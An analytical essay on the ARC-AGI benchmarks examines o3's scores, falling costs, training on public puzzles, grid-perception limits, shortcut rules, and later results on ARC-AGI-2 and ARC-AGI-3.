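Ord's estimate of five years was much too long. At a fourfold reduction each year, the price would have taken more than four years to fall by a factor of 390, but it took one. By early 2026 a model scored well above 88% for about a tenth of the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. Ord had said that the numbers were uncertain, though, and "less than six years" turned out to be true. The LessWrong commenter was right about the direction and roughly right about the size of the fall, but wrong about the date by at least several months. Believers in the new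 method would have had a serious problem if the price had stayed near $4,560, so their forecast deserves some credit.

The factor of 390 exaggerates the general progress, though, because its baseline is the wasteful high-compute run. That run cost about 170 times as much as o3-preview's low-compute run and scored 12 points higher, so any model that reached 88% without so many repetitions would avoid most of the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.3 times cheaper than the low-compute run, but it scored 15 points higher. The drop from $27 to $0.49 for a score of about 75% better measures how much cheaper the same performance became in 11 months. That drop is still more than ten times the annual reduction Ord had assumed.

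### What the price comparison leaves out

A list price can be a poor measure of the computation a model uses. OpenAI charges $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro and $14 for the ordinary GPT-5.2, and it doesn't explain how much of the twelvefold difference covers computation and how much is profit. Prices also fall when chips improve or competitors undercut each other, even if the models are no more efficient. o3-preview has no list price at all. ARC Prize's December comparison would have shown an improvement of about 2,900 times if it had kept the o1-pro price for one more day, and about 290 times if it had used the original o1 price.

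Token counts avoid some of these problems. At GPT-5.2 Pro's price of $168 per million tokens, its $11.64 per puzzle covers at most about 69,000 tokens. In the high-compute run, o3-preview used 57 million per puzzle, more than 800 times as many, and each of its 1,024 samples averaged about 56,000. This suggests that a model no longer needs huge numbers of attempts to score about 90%, which is the point that mattered to Mitchell. If GPT-5.2 Pro also makes attempts that OpenAI doesn't bill for, the real reduction is smaller. But the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 86.2% on its highest setting, about level with the high-compute run, so a score at that level does not seem to depend on unbilled attempts by the Pro version.

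Some small research systems allow a comparison that doesn't depend on prices. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The language model in the MIT group's system had more than 1,000 times as many. CompressARC learns each puzzle with no earlier training, takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics chip, and solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles. Neither comes near o3-preview's score, but they show that a fair share of these puzzles can be solved without heavy computation. Chollet and colleagues still wrote in January 2026 that closing the efficiency gap would take fundamental science and new ideas. Within a few months, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the yearly competition's budget of about $0.42 a puzzle, at $0.52 a puzzle on the older test, though it is a private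 model and could not have entered.

The later models may also have been trained on more ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found signs that Gemini 3's training had included a good deal of ARC data. They believed this helped the model but could not work out by how much. A model trained on many such puzzles can recognise a type of rule sooner and will need fewer attempts to find it, so part of the fall in price may come from familiarity with ARC and would not carry over to other kinds of problems.

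## Training on the public puzzles, and what the score measured

o3's familiarity with ARC was an issue from the day OpenAI announced the model. ARC Prize labelled it "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 300 of the public practice puzzles. Some readers thought this ruined the result, while others thought the puzzles were meant to be used for training.

### What OpenAI disclosed

In a social media post quoted by Mowshowitz, Rythm Garg, who worked on o3 at OpenAI, wrote that the model behind all the reported scores was "fully general". He added that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training material, and that OpenAI had not given the finished model any extra training on a particular subject. If so, no special version of o3 existed for ARC, and the same model produced the results in mathematics and programming. Garg's account contradicts Mitchell's earlier statement in *Did OpenAI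 Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that OpenAI had "fine-tuned" o3 on the puzzles, which usually means a separate last stage of training.

Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, asked whether the team had been thinking about ARC when it designed the training. Garg said it had not, and that people at OpenAI saw ARC as one of many well-made tests for monitoring progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said something similar on the broadcast. He seems to have begun by denying that OpenAI targeted the test, but he broke off mid-sentence and said that the company did target it, though it had done no work specific to the test. Marcus complained that the remark added to the confusion, because an ordinary viewer could conclude that o3 had taken the test without preparation.

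These statements don't show how OpenAI used the 300 puzzles. It may have shown the model each puzzle with its solution, as text to learn from. Or it may have included them in the reinforcement learning, which would teach the model more about solving such puzzles. "A tiny fraction" could still mean a lot of practice, since the training run was enormous and there were only 300 small puzzles.

### Practice puzzles and leaked puzzles

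The rules allow training on the public training set, which Chollet and colleagues intended partly for that purpose. A program may have to learn from examples what a child already knows, such as that objects hold together.

Training on the hidden test puzzles would be cheating, and nobody has shown that OpenAI did it. OpenAI could have done so, because ARC Prize had sent the semi-private puzzles to OpenAI's servers when testing earlier models. Those prompts contained no solutions, but a few employees could have worked them out in a day. Such training should have raised o3-preview's scores on the semi-private puzzles relative to the public ones, and there is no sign that it did. The gaps between its public and semi-private scores, 7 and 4 points, match those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

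In April 2025, ARC Prize wrote that o3-preview's training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that means 750 of the 1,000 puzzles, which would have to include most of the public evaluation set. ARC Prize presumably meant 75% of the public training set, as it had written in December, since it raised no concern about the evaluation scores.

### Whether a general system should need the practice

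Marcus objected that training on hundreds of practice puzzles made the comparison with people unfair, because people don't need them. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the rules. He quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a system close to AGI would no longer need training on the particular task it was about to perform.

Mowshowitz replied that the previous leaders on ARC had trained on far more puzzles than o3-preview's 300, including Jack Cole's system, which had trained on millions of generated ones. He gave OpenAI credit for using so few puzzles and a very simple prompt. He also saw no reason for a developer to leave out good training data, and noted that people who want to do well on a test practise too. Chollet had tried to design a test that nobody could train for, and Mowshowitz called it an excellent attempt that had failed.

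The reply works well for the competition entries, which o3-preview beat by more than 20 points with much less training on ARC, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. The reply doesn't help with the comparison that impressed people most, between o3-preview's 75.7% and o1's 32% or GPT-4o's 5%. OpenAI did not report deliberately training either of those earlier models on ARC. If it didn't train them that way, some unknown part of the gain came from the change in training material rather than better reasoning.

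Marcus is also right about people, since most participants in the large human study saw only five puzzles each. But his objection is more about how o3 got its ability than whether it had any. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, 300 practice puzzles would reduce the credit o3 deserves but not eliminate it, because every hidden puzzle has its own rule.

A user quoted by Mowshowitz went further than Marcus and claimed that o3 reasoned no better than the previous model and differed only in having been trained on ARC. Roon of OpenAI answered that o3 had also improved on other reasoning tests. This is a good answer, because practice with coloured grids can't plausibly explain an estimated Codeforces rating of 2,727. The gains on other tests make it likely that general improvement produced some of the ARC gain, but we can't tell from them how much.

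### The missing comparison

OpenAI could have settled the matter by testing a version of the same model trained without the ARC puzzles. Marcus credits the scientist Adan Becerra with the suggestion and reports that Chollet publicly agreed. Mitchell also wanted to know whether o3 would do as well without that training.

In its December 2024 post, ARC Prize wrote that it had "not yet tested the ARC-untrained model". It has amended the post several times, most recently in December 2025 to update the prices, but left that sentence in place. No one appears to have published such a test since. Outsiders could not run one because OpenAI never released o3-preview.

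Some skeptics took OpenAI's silence as an admission, reasoning that it would have published a good score from a model not trained on the ARC puzzles if it had one. That inference is weaker if Garg was right that the puzzles were mixed into the general training, because OpenAI would then have had no such model to test. To get one, it would have had to repeat part of an expensive training run without the 300 puzzles. The test itself would have cost far less, at about $2,700 for the low-compute run on the semi-private set.

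Because no test measured how much training on the public puzzles raised o3's score, each side can assume a figure that suits its view, such as 40 points for a skeptic or 2 for a believer.

### The retest in April 2025

The closest substitute for a test of the preview without ARC training is ARC Prize's April 2025 test of the released o3, which OpenAI said it had not trained directly on ARC. The released model scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium, compared with the preview's 75.7%. At medium it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

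ARC Prize listed several other ways in which the released o3 differed from the preview, so the practice puzzles may not explain all of the missing 23 points. The table adds how each difference would probably have affected the released model's score.

| Difference from o3-preview | Probable effect on the released model's score |
|---|---|
| No direct training on ARC | Lower |
| Less computation available for each answer | Lower |
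| Tuning for chat and products | Unclear, perhaps lower |
| A different model, which also accepts images | Unclear |
| Likely indirect exposure to the public puzzles, which have been online for years | Higher than for a model that had never seen them |

If less computation and tuning for product use account for some of the 23-point gap, training on the public puzzles added fewer than 23 points. It could have added more if the released model was better in other ways. The released model may also have been exposed to the puzzles indirectly, which would hide part of the training's effect.

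The high setting might have come closer to o3-preview's level of effort, but it never produced a usable score. The model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before ARC Prize gave up, and it got 82% of those right, or about 30. ARC Prize warned against relying on that figure because earlier answers were more accurate and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings had also failed.

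Marcus treated all this as a failed replication in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*. He quoted Knoop of ARC Prize, who said that the high setting had used up a budget of more than $50,000 with fewer than half the puzzles answered. Marcus wrote that he was "getting Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

He was right that customers could not get the performance they had seen in December, and that selling a weaker model under the same name was likely to confuse people. But this was a different model, so its result was not a failed replication of the earlier one.

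Marcus also argued that the released o3 was arguably worse than the MIT test-time training system, which he put at 61%, against 56% for o3. He added the caution "if the measures are the same", and they are not. The MIT figure comes from the easier public evaluation set. On the semi-private set that system scored 47.5%, below the released o3's 53%. (His 56% may leave out the seven missing answers, since 53 right out of 93 is 57%.)

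The retest supports the believers more than Marcus allowed. The released o3, which had no direct ARC training, scored 53%, while o1 had reached at most 32%. ARC Prize observed that systems that write a single chain of thought had tended to level off at about 30%. So much of the rise from o1 to o3 probably did not depend on the 300 puzzles, unless indirect exposure helped the released o3 much more than it had helped o1. Skeptics can still say that nobody knows what produced the rest of the rise.

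### How much of the difficulty is reading the grid

Even if training on the public puzzles contributed little to the score, the puzzles might not measure what their name suggests. A few days after the announcement, Bober-Irizar, who blogs as anokas, set out his evidence about large grids in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*.

He sorted the 400 public evaluation puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstrations and looked at how often each model solved puzzles of each size. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and poorly above about 512 cells. o3-preview continued to do well up to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, roughly the number in three demonstrations with 13-by-13 grids. Raising a model's limit from 512 to 4,096 cells therefore brings most of the puzzles within its range, so its score can rise sharply even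 if its reasoning has improved only modestly.

Bober-Irizar used the results of the large human study to check whether bigger puzzles simply need more reasoning. People found some puzzles much harder than others, but the difficulty did not depend on size. o3-preview did better than the average participant on small puzzles but worse on the largest.

Bober-Irizar then tested o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, on puzzles he had enlarged without changing their rules. ARC Prize had recorded the model as solving 57 public puzzles. When he ran those again, it solved 39 on the first try. He enlarged only those 39, duplicating every row and column so that each cell became a two-by-two block, and o1-mini solved 8 of the enlarged versions.

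Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because the model's answers vary from run to run. It had failed 18 of the original 57 on a second try with no change in size. If it had lost the same share of the remaining 39, it would still have solved about 27, so chance alone does not explain a result of 8.

Language models have this trouble because they receive a grid as one long line of text. Two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart, and the model has to work out that they belong to the same object. It also has to write out as many as 1,800 tokens without losing its place. In earlier work, Bober-Irizar and a colleague found that older models could score up to twice as high when allowed to try each puzzle both by rows and by columns. In several of o3-preview's failures, Bober-Irizar thought the model had clearly understood the rule but skipped a row or produced a grid of the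 wrong size.

This analysis suggests that the ARC scores exaggerated the jump to o3, which supports the skeptics. It also suggests that the scores understated how well earlier models could reason, which weakens Chollet's case against those models. On this view, progress was steadier than the chart showed, and the apparent breakthrough was partly an effect of the grid sizes Chollet happened to use.

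This evidence is limited because Bober-Irizar enlarged puzzles only for o1-mini. He had no access to o3 and found o1 too expensive. The ability to handle large grids may still be relevant. He noted that an AGI could reasonably be expected to have it, and many jobs require keeping track of hundreds of details over a long piece of work. But it is a different ability from finding an unfamiliar rule, and anyone who cites o3's score as evidence that it can find such rules has to allow for its ability to handle large grids.

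### Right answers from unintended rules

In December 2024, Mitchell asked whether o3 solved the puzzles using the abstractions they were meant to test. Her group at the Santa Fe Institute investigated this the following year by asking models to state the rule they had found as well as draw the grid (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*).

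They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, with 480 test grids in all. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each had one attempt per grid. Team members then sorted the models' stated rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations without capturing it, and those that didn't fit the demonstrations.

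In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's stated rule was correct. Gemini's was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and delete the first two. This rule fits every demonstration, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which did not even fit the demonstrations.

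With puzzles given as text, o3 produced the right grid 77% of the time, or 76% when it could also write and run Python code. People got 73% right. But when o3 could use Python, the rule it stated was wrong or unintended for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. So o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule on about 55% of the test grids.

The human figure is uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, usually because the rules were unclear or missing. If all of those people had used shortcuts, the human rate would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points.

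People also saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, while o3 read rows of digits. People given only digits might notice patterns in the numbers too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but argue that whatever people would do with digits, a high score isn't enough to infer humanlike abstraction.

A model's stated rule may not reflect how it solved the puzzle, but the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the team checked. Sorting the rules took judgement, but when four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, they agreed in about 85% of cases. When the team ran a subset three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall rates hardly changed.

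The pattern reversed when the models saw pictures instead of text. o3 drew only 6% of the grids correctly, and 29% with Python. With Python, though, it stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so it often understood puzzles whose answers it couldn't draw. This fits Bober-Irizar's view that models lose many points on perception and drawing, and it means that scores can understate a model's abstraction as well as overstate it.

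The study supports moderate skepticism about o3. Roughly a quarter of the released model's successes on these easy puzzles relied on something less general than the idea being tested. The rest relied on the intended rule, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that o3 was only guessing or matching surface patterns. The study did not cover o3-preview, and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which combine more ideas, may leave less room for shortcuts.

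In a small experiment, the group also gave GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025, the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with symbols such as "!" and "?" in place of the digits. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, yet the score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's training on ARC puzzles, which would have accustomed it to digits. Punctuation may also be harder for a language model to handle in a grid, since it appears more often in other roles. Either way, about 14 points of the score depended on notation, which should not matter. GPT-5.2 still solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles in a notation it had probably never been trained on, which is more than most people solve.

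A larger study checked whether models apply a rule consistently. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, for the same 16 concepts. They tested only models that anyone can download, so o3 was not included. The best model solved 63% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

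The low figure partly reflects a strict standard. A model that always found the right rule but had a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. But a model that got 63% of grids right, with its successes spread at random, would almost never get all ten. The models seem to handle some puzzles reliably and many others only partly. A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has a single test grid, so its score can't distinguish between the two.

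Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar patterns inside the model even when their rules were otherwise quite different. Sharing a broader concept, such as inside and outside, had much less effect on how similar the patterns were. This is evidence of limited abstraction, in which the models had general representations of operations on objects but weaker representations of the relations that determine which object to change.

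### Pfister and Jud's case against the puzzles

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that o3's score would not be evidence of progress towards AGI even if the model had found the intended rule every time, because the puzzles are the wrong kind of problem. Both were ARC insiders who worked at Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023.

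They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little prior knowledge. They contrast this with skill, which works only under conditions known in advance. Many problems have to be framed before anyone can solve them. A person planning a journey, for example, has to decide what matters, such as money or time, before comparing routes. They argue that ARC's puzzles are already framed, because solving each one means finding the simplest combination of operations, such as moving, recolouring or mirroring, from a small, fixed set.

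The demonstrations also let a solver check proposed rules before submitting an answer, so a program with enough computing power can try huge numbers of them. In real life, people can rarely test a guess before acting on it. For example, someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. A robot can rehearse an action in simulation, but only if its makers already know enough about the situation to simulate it.

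They conclude from this that o3 scored well by searching through possibilities with stored knowledge and a lot of computing power, rather than by intelligence. They also see training on ARC puzzles as a sign that a system relies on skill.

Pfister and Jud's argument is weakest where it moves from the puzzles to o3. Their account of how o3 works relies on Chollet's guess about an enormous search, which fits poorly with the low-compute run. Nobody gave o3-preview a set of operations, either. It received rows of digits and an instruction to find the common rule, and had to work out that some of the digits formed objects. The grid-size results suggest that this was a large part of the difficulty, so o3 did at least some of the framing that Pfister and Jud think ARC leaves out.

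They also treat training too strictly. By their own definition, intelligence comes in degrees and depends on how much a system achieves with how little knowledge. A model that learns from 300 puzzles and then solves 75 of 100 new ones has had some practice, but it has also generalised from that practice.

Pfister and Jud's point about the puzzles, which skeptics on LessWrong had also made, does not depend on how o3 works, and it still holds despite these objections. To test what ARC leaves out, they propose placing systems in simulated worlds the systems know nothing about, such as a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe, and measuring how efficiently they reach set goals. A low score on that test would be evidence against AGI, but in their view no score on ARC-AGI-1 could have been strong evidence for it. They could have made this objection before December 2024, while the best entries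 were still stuck near 55%, and it would have been more convincing then.

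## The harder successor: ARC-AGI-2 and what happened to it

Pfister and Jud wanted a different kind of test, but ARC Prize made a smaller change. ARC-AGI-2, launched on 24 March 2025, kept the coloured grids and the two attempts per puzzle but made the rules harder to find. A model with a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules should have kept a good part of its score. ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would have dropped from 75.7% to about 4%. Within a year and a half, other models were scoring above 90%.

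### What makes the puzzles harder

A solver could complete most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by finding one overall rule, such as "objects fall down". *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes new puzzles that combine rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured objects, and fit each object into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up.

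Some puzzles include a detail that changes how the rule applies. In one, shapes must be stacked at the side of the grid, and the colour of their outline determines which side. Others contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. In one, a few coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, so if a red rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes becomes red. ARC Prize (2025) reported that models given this puzzle looked for symmetry and tried mirroring, but did not treat the rectangles as symbols.

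The grids are also generally larger and hold more objects. Bober-Irizar had found that models lose accuracy on large grids even when the rule stays the same, so some of the drop from ARC-AGI-1 may have come from reading and drawing bigger grids. The published scores don't separate this effect from that of the harder rules.

ARC Prize also tried to keep out puzzles that a program can solve by trying huge numbers of rules. It removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that any team had solved in the 2020 competition, where most successful programs worked that way. Reviewers then checked the remaining puzzles by eye for pairs that a single program could probably solve. The 2020 winner scored 17% on the older semi-private set and 1.6% on the new one.

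Search can still solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program with no neural network that looks for short rules fitting the demonstrations. It solves 13% of the public evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of CPU time each. Built-in ideas about objects and shapes guide its search, unlike the blind search that ARC Prize wanted to defeat, but the program is still very different from a large reasoning model.

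### How people did

ARC Prize had taken its human averages for ARC-AGI-1 from other groups' studies, but for ARC-AGI-2 it tested people itself, mostly in San Diego. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people came to 90-minute sessions and worked alone at computers. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and got 62% right, spending a median of 2.3 minutes on each. Experience in programming or mathematics made no clear difference.

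There are several other figures for human performance. The launch post gave 60% for the average person. Chollet and colleagues give 66% of attempted grids, and 75% when they average puzzle by puzzle. ARC Prize's leaderboard gives 100%, which means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. The evaluation sets included only puzzles that met this condition, so the 100% was guaranteed. It is the combined result of hundreds of people, and no single person is known to have achieved it. The launch post put it in the same row as a figure of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, which matches the score of one person who had taken that whole test.

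The condition also let in some puzzles that most people can't solve. ARC Prize had about nine or ten people try each one. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, so about 26% of such puzzles would pass as solvable by ordinary people. A writer on LessWrong estimated from a chart in the paper that about 4.8 people had solved the typical semi-private puzzle, which puts the average person's score near 50%. One Effective Altruism Forum reader who mentioned having an Oxford doctorate could not solve the puzzle with the coloured key in a few minutes, and someone who replied had at first missed one of its rules.

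The pay may have lowered the human scores somewhat. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they had reason to skip difficult puzzles and look for easier ones.

Still, people did about as well on the new test as on the old one. Online participants in the large ARC-AGI-1 study had averaged 60.2% on the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts. The groups and conditions differed, so the similarity may be partly luck, but human scores did not drop the way o3's did.

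### What Chollet had forecast

In ARC Prize's December 2024 post, Chollet wrote that early data suggested o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute. He added that a smart person would still score over 95% with no training.

He was right about o3 by a wide margin. ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would score 4% with low compute and thought it might reach 15% to 20% with high compute, at thousands of dollars a puzzle. o3-preview was never tested on ARC-AGI-2, so ARC Prize extrapolated both numbers from older puzzles it had carried over into the new test.

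ARC Prize tested the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. The model scored 1.9% at its low setting and 2.9% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 15 of the 120 puzzles and got about one of them right.

Chollet's forecast about people is still unresolved. The average of 60% doesn't contradict it, because he was talking about a smart person. But each participant saw only about 33 test grids from a pool of more than 1,800, so the study has no individual score on a full evaluation set, and the guaranteed 100% can't substitute for one.

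### Whether the goalposts moved

ARC-AGI-2 was released three months after o3 did well on the first test, but the dates of its development mostly clear Chollet of moving the goalposts in response. He wrote in December 2024 that the new version had been in the works since 2022, and the later paper puts the start in late 2021. Participants were already trying candidate puzzles in November 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o3.

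The paper presents the work begun in 2021 as a response to a list of weaknesses in ARC-AGI-1, including the risk that some 10,000 scores disclosed over four competitions had leaked information about the private puzzles. The last of those competitions took place in 2024, so the work cannot have begun as a response to the whole list.

ARC Prize also chose puzzles with models like o3 in mind. Its list of changes includes new puzzles written to challenge AI reasoning systems, based on a study of where they failed. No leading reasoning system had solved any of the examples in the launch post. The design was fair, since people could solve the puzzles, but it partly explains the low first score, so 4% doesn't measure o3's success rate on new puzzles in general.

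Another version of the charge concerns what a pass would mean. In June 2024 Chollet said that 80% on the first test would "quite possibly" put the field on track for AGI, and six months later he stressed that passing it did not amount to AGI. These statements are compatible, though the emphasis had changed. When ARC-AGI-2 launched, he and his colleagues said, according to The Decoder, that a system could solve both tests without being AGI. Nobody could then accuse them of devaluing a pass after the fact, but it also meant that a pass would do little to support the case for short timelines.

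### Two readings of a score near zero

Skeptics thought the low scores showed how shallow the first result had been. Data Phoenix, a newsletter, wrote that most people can handle both sets of puzzles with little or no preparation, whereas models at best generalise within one type of task. The human averages support the claim about people. If o3-preview had learned what people know when they solve these puzzles, it should not have lost 95% of its score when the rules became more complicated.

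The Effective Altruism Forum post that compared the released o3's 3% with the average person's 60% called the result clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence, and said it disproved the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. Its author expected models two years later to be only somewhat better, and proposed the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best measure of progress towards AGI they knew of, but granted that solving the test would not make a system AGI.

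People who expect AGI soon could answer that models normally score very low on new tests at first. Language models had also scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1 before their scores suddenly rose.

A score this low also carries very little information. On 120 puzzles, 4% is about five. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. In their May 2025 table, seven systems that ranged from 17% to 56% on ARC-AGI-1 all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. o3-mini on its high setting had scored 0.0% at the benchmark's launch in March and 3.0% in May. The test could show that none of these systems was good at the new puzzles, but not which was closest or how close it was.

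As a rough model, suppose an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes one step of reasoning, an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes six, and a system must get every step right. A system that gets 53% of single steps right, which was the released o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, would solve 0.53⁶, or about 2%, of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. At 90% per step it would solve 53%, and at 97.5% it would solve 86%. The model is too simple, since it gives about 19% for o3-preview's low-compute run instead of the estimated 4%. But it shows that a system could score near zero on the harder test and need only more reliable reasoning of a kind it already has, rather than a major new idea.

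In April 2025, the low scores were good evidence against Cowen's claim and against any claim that o3 could find unfamiliar rules as reliably as a person. But they gave little indication of how long that gap would last, which was the two sides' main disagreement.

### From 3% to 95%

The gap closed quickly.

| Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 4% | ARC Prize's estimate for o3-preview, low-compute run |
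| April 2025 | 2.9% | Released o3, medium setting |
| November 2025 | 24.0% | Winner of the yearly competition, on the private set |
| End of 2025 | about 54% | Best score on ARC Prize's leaderboard |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | Best score that month |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table, published with GPT-6 Astra |

Models took five years to reach about 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and eleven months on ARC-AGI-2. In the July 2026 commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto recalled how much harder the second test had seemed "a year and a half ago" and observed that the charts for the two tests now looked the same.

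Scores in the yearly competition rose much more slowly. Entries get only about $50 worth of computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that the top three teams of 2025 scored 24%, 17% and 13%. Case and Danger later combined their program with the winning one and reached 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, ARC Prize still offers a prize for the first entry to reach 85%, and the offer will roll over to 2027 if nobody wins it. A skeptic who cares about efficiency can say that ARC-AGI-2 remains unsolved on its original terms, as ARC-AGI-1 was in December 2024.

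The forum post had recommended a measure that then rose from about 3% to 95% in 17 months, which is hard to reconcile with the post's forecast that models would become only somewhat better. But the author correctly suspected that at least one prominent forecast of AGI would expire before anyone solved ARC-AGI-2. Elon Musk had forecast AGI in 2025, and the best score at the end of that year was 54%.

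A skeptic on the same forum had thought the best score might still be below 60% on 1 January 2026. After the scores had risen, the skeptic noted that it was, though only by 6 points. The skeptic quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had lost trust in benchmarks during 2025 and warned that developers can train on problems resembling any test that a computer can grade. The skeptic did not know whether AI companies had done this with ARC-AGI-2, but thought a benchmark might mean less the more a company cared about it, and suggested judging AI by whether it does valuable real-world work.

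Doubting a test as models begin to pass it is defensible, though it may look convenient, because training on similar puzzles raises scores and hardly ever lowers them. If models fail when their developers had every incentive to prepare them, the failure is informative, while a pass might come from the preparation. But a skeptic can't call the leaderboard the best measure of progress and then disregard it when scores improve.

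ARC Prize came to share the suspicion. *ARC-AGI-3*, its 2026 paper on the next test, describes how a developer could have a model write and solve new puzzles, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until it had covered millions of puzzles. The hidden puzzles would then resemble ones the model had already seen. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both earlier tests, intentionally or not.

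Its evidence comes from a run of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. The assignment is arbitrary, so Gemini's training data must have included ARC material. That was already likely, because the public puzzles had been online for years. The colours don't show whether Google generated puzzles in bulk, or how many points any such training added.

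The same paper treats progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that models now "excel at reasoning", and credits the two tests with signalling the arrival of useful coding agents. Both claims could be partly true. But if dense training on similar puzzles can remove the need to adapt, as the paper argues, a rising score is weaker evidence of reasoning than the paper suggests. This was the dispute over o3's 300 practice puzzles on a larger scale, and again there was no test of the same model trained without such puzzles.

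### The same sequence with ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, a month after Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. At least two people finished each game on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one game finished it, while six of the twelve who tried another did not.

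The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that the scores mean something different from those on the grids. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level. A model can therefore get a low total by completing levels inefficiently as well as by failing to complete them.

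Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.50%, according to the revised April version of the paper. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models would notice that a button rotated an object without working out what the rotation was for, or would mistake an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Breakout. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Alberto said that if the trend continued, models would saturate this test too by the end of the year.

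They needed about two months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with another. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories.

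The second harness exists because OpenAI complained about the standard one. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly on test settings that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. It reported 38.3% with its own settings. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI wrote of a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted that general settings were fair if they were available to every customer and nobody had made them for the test. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the second seems more appropriate for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago.

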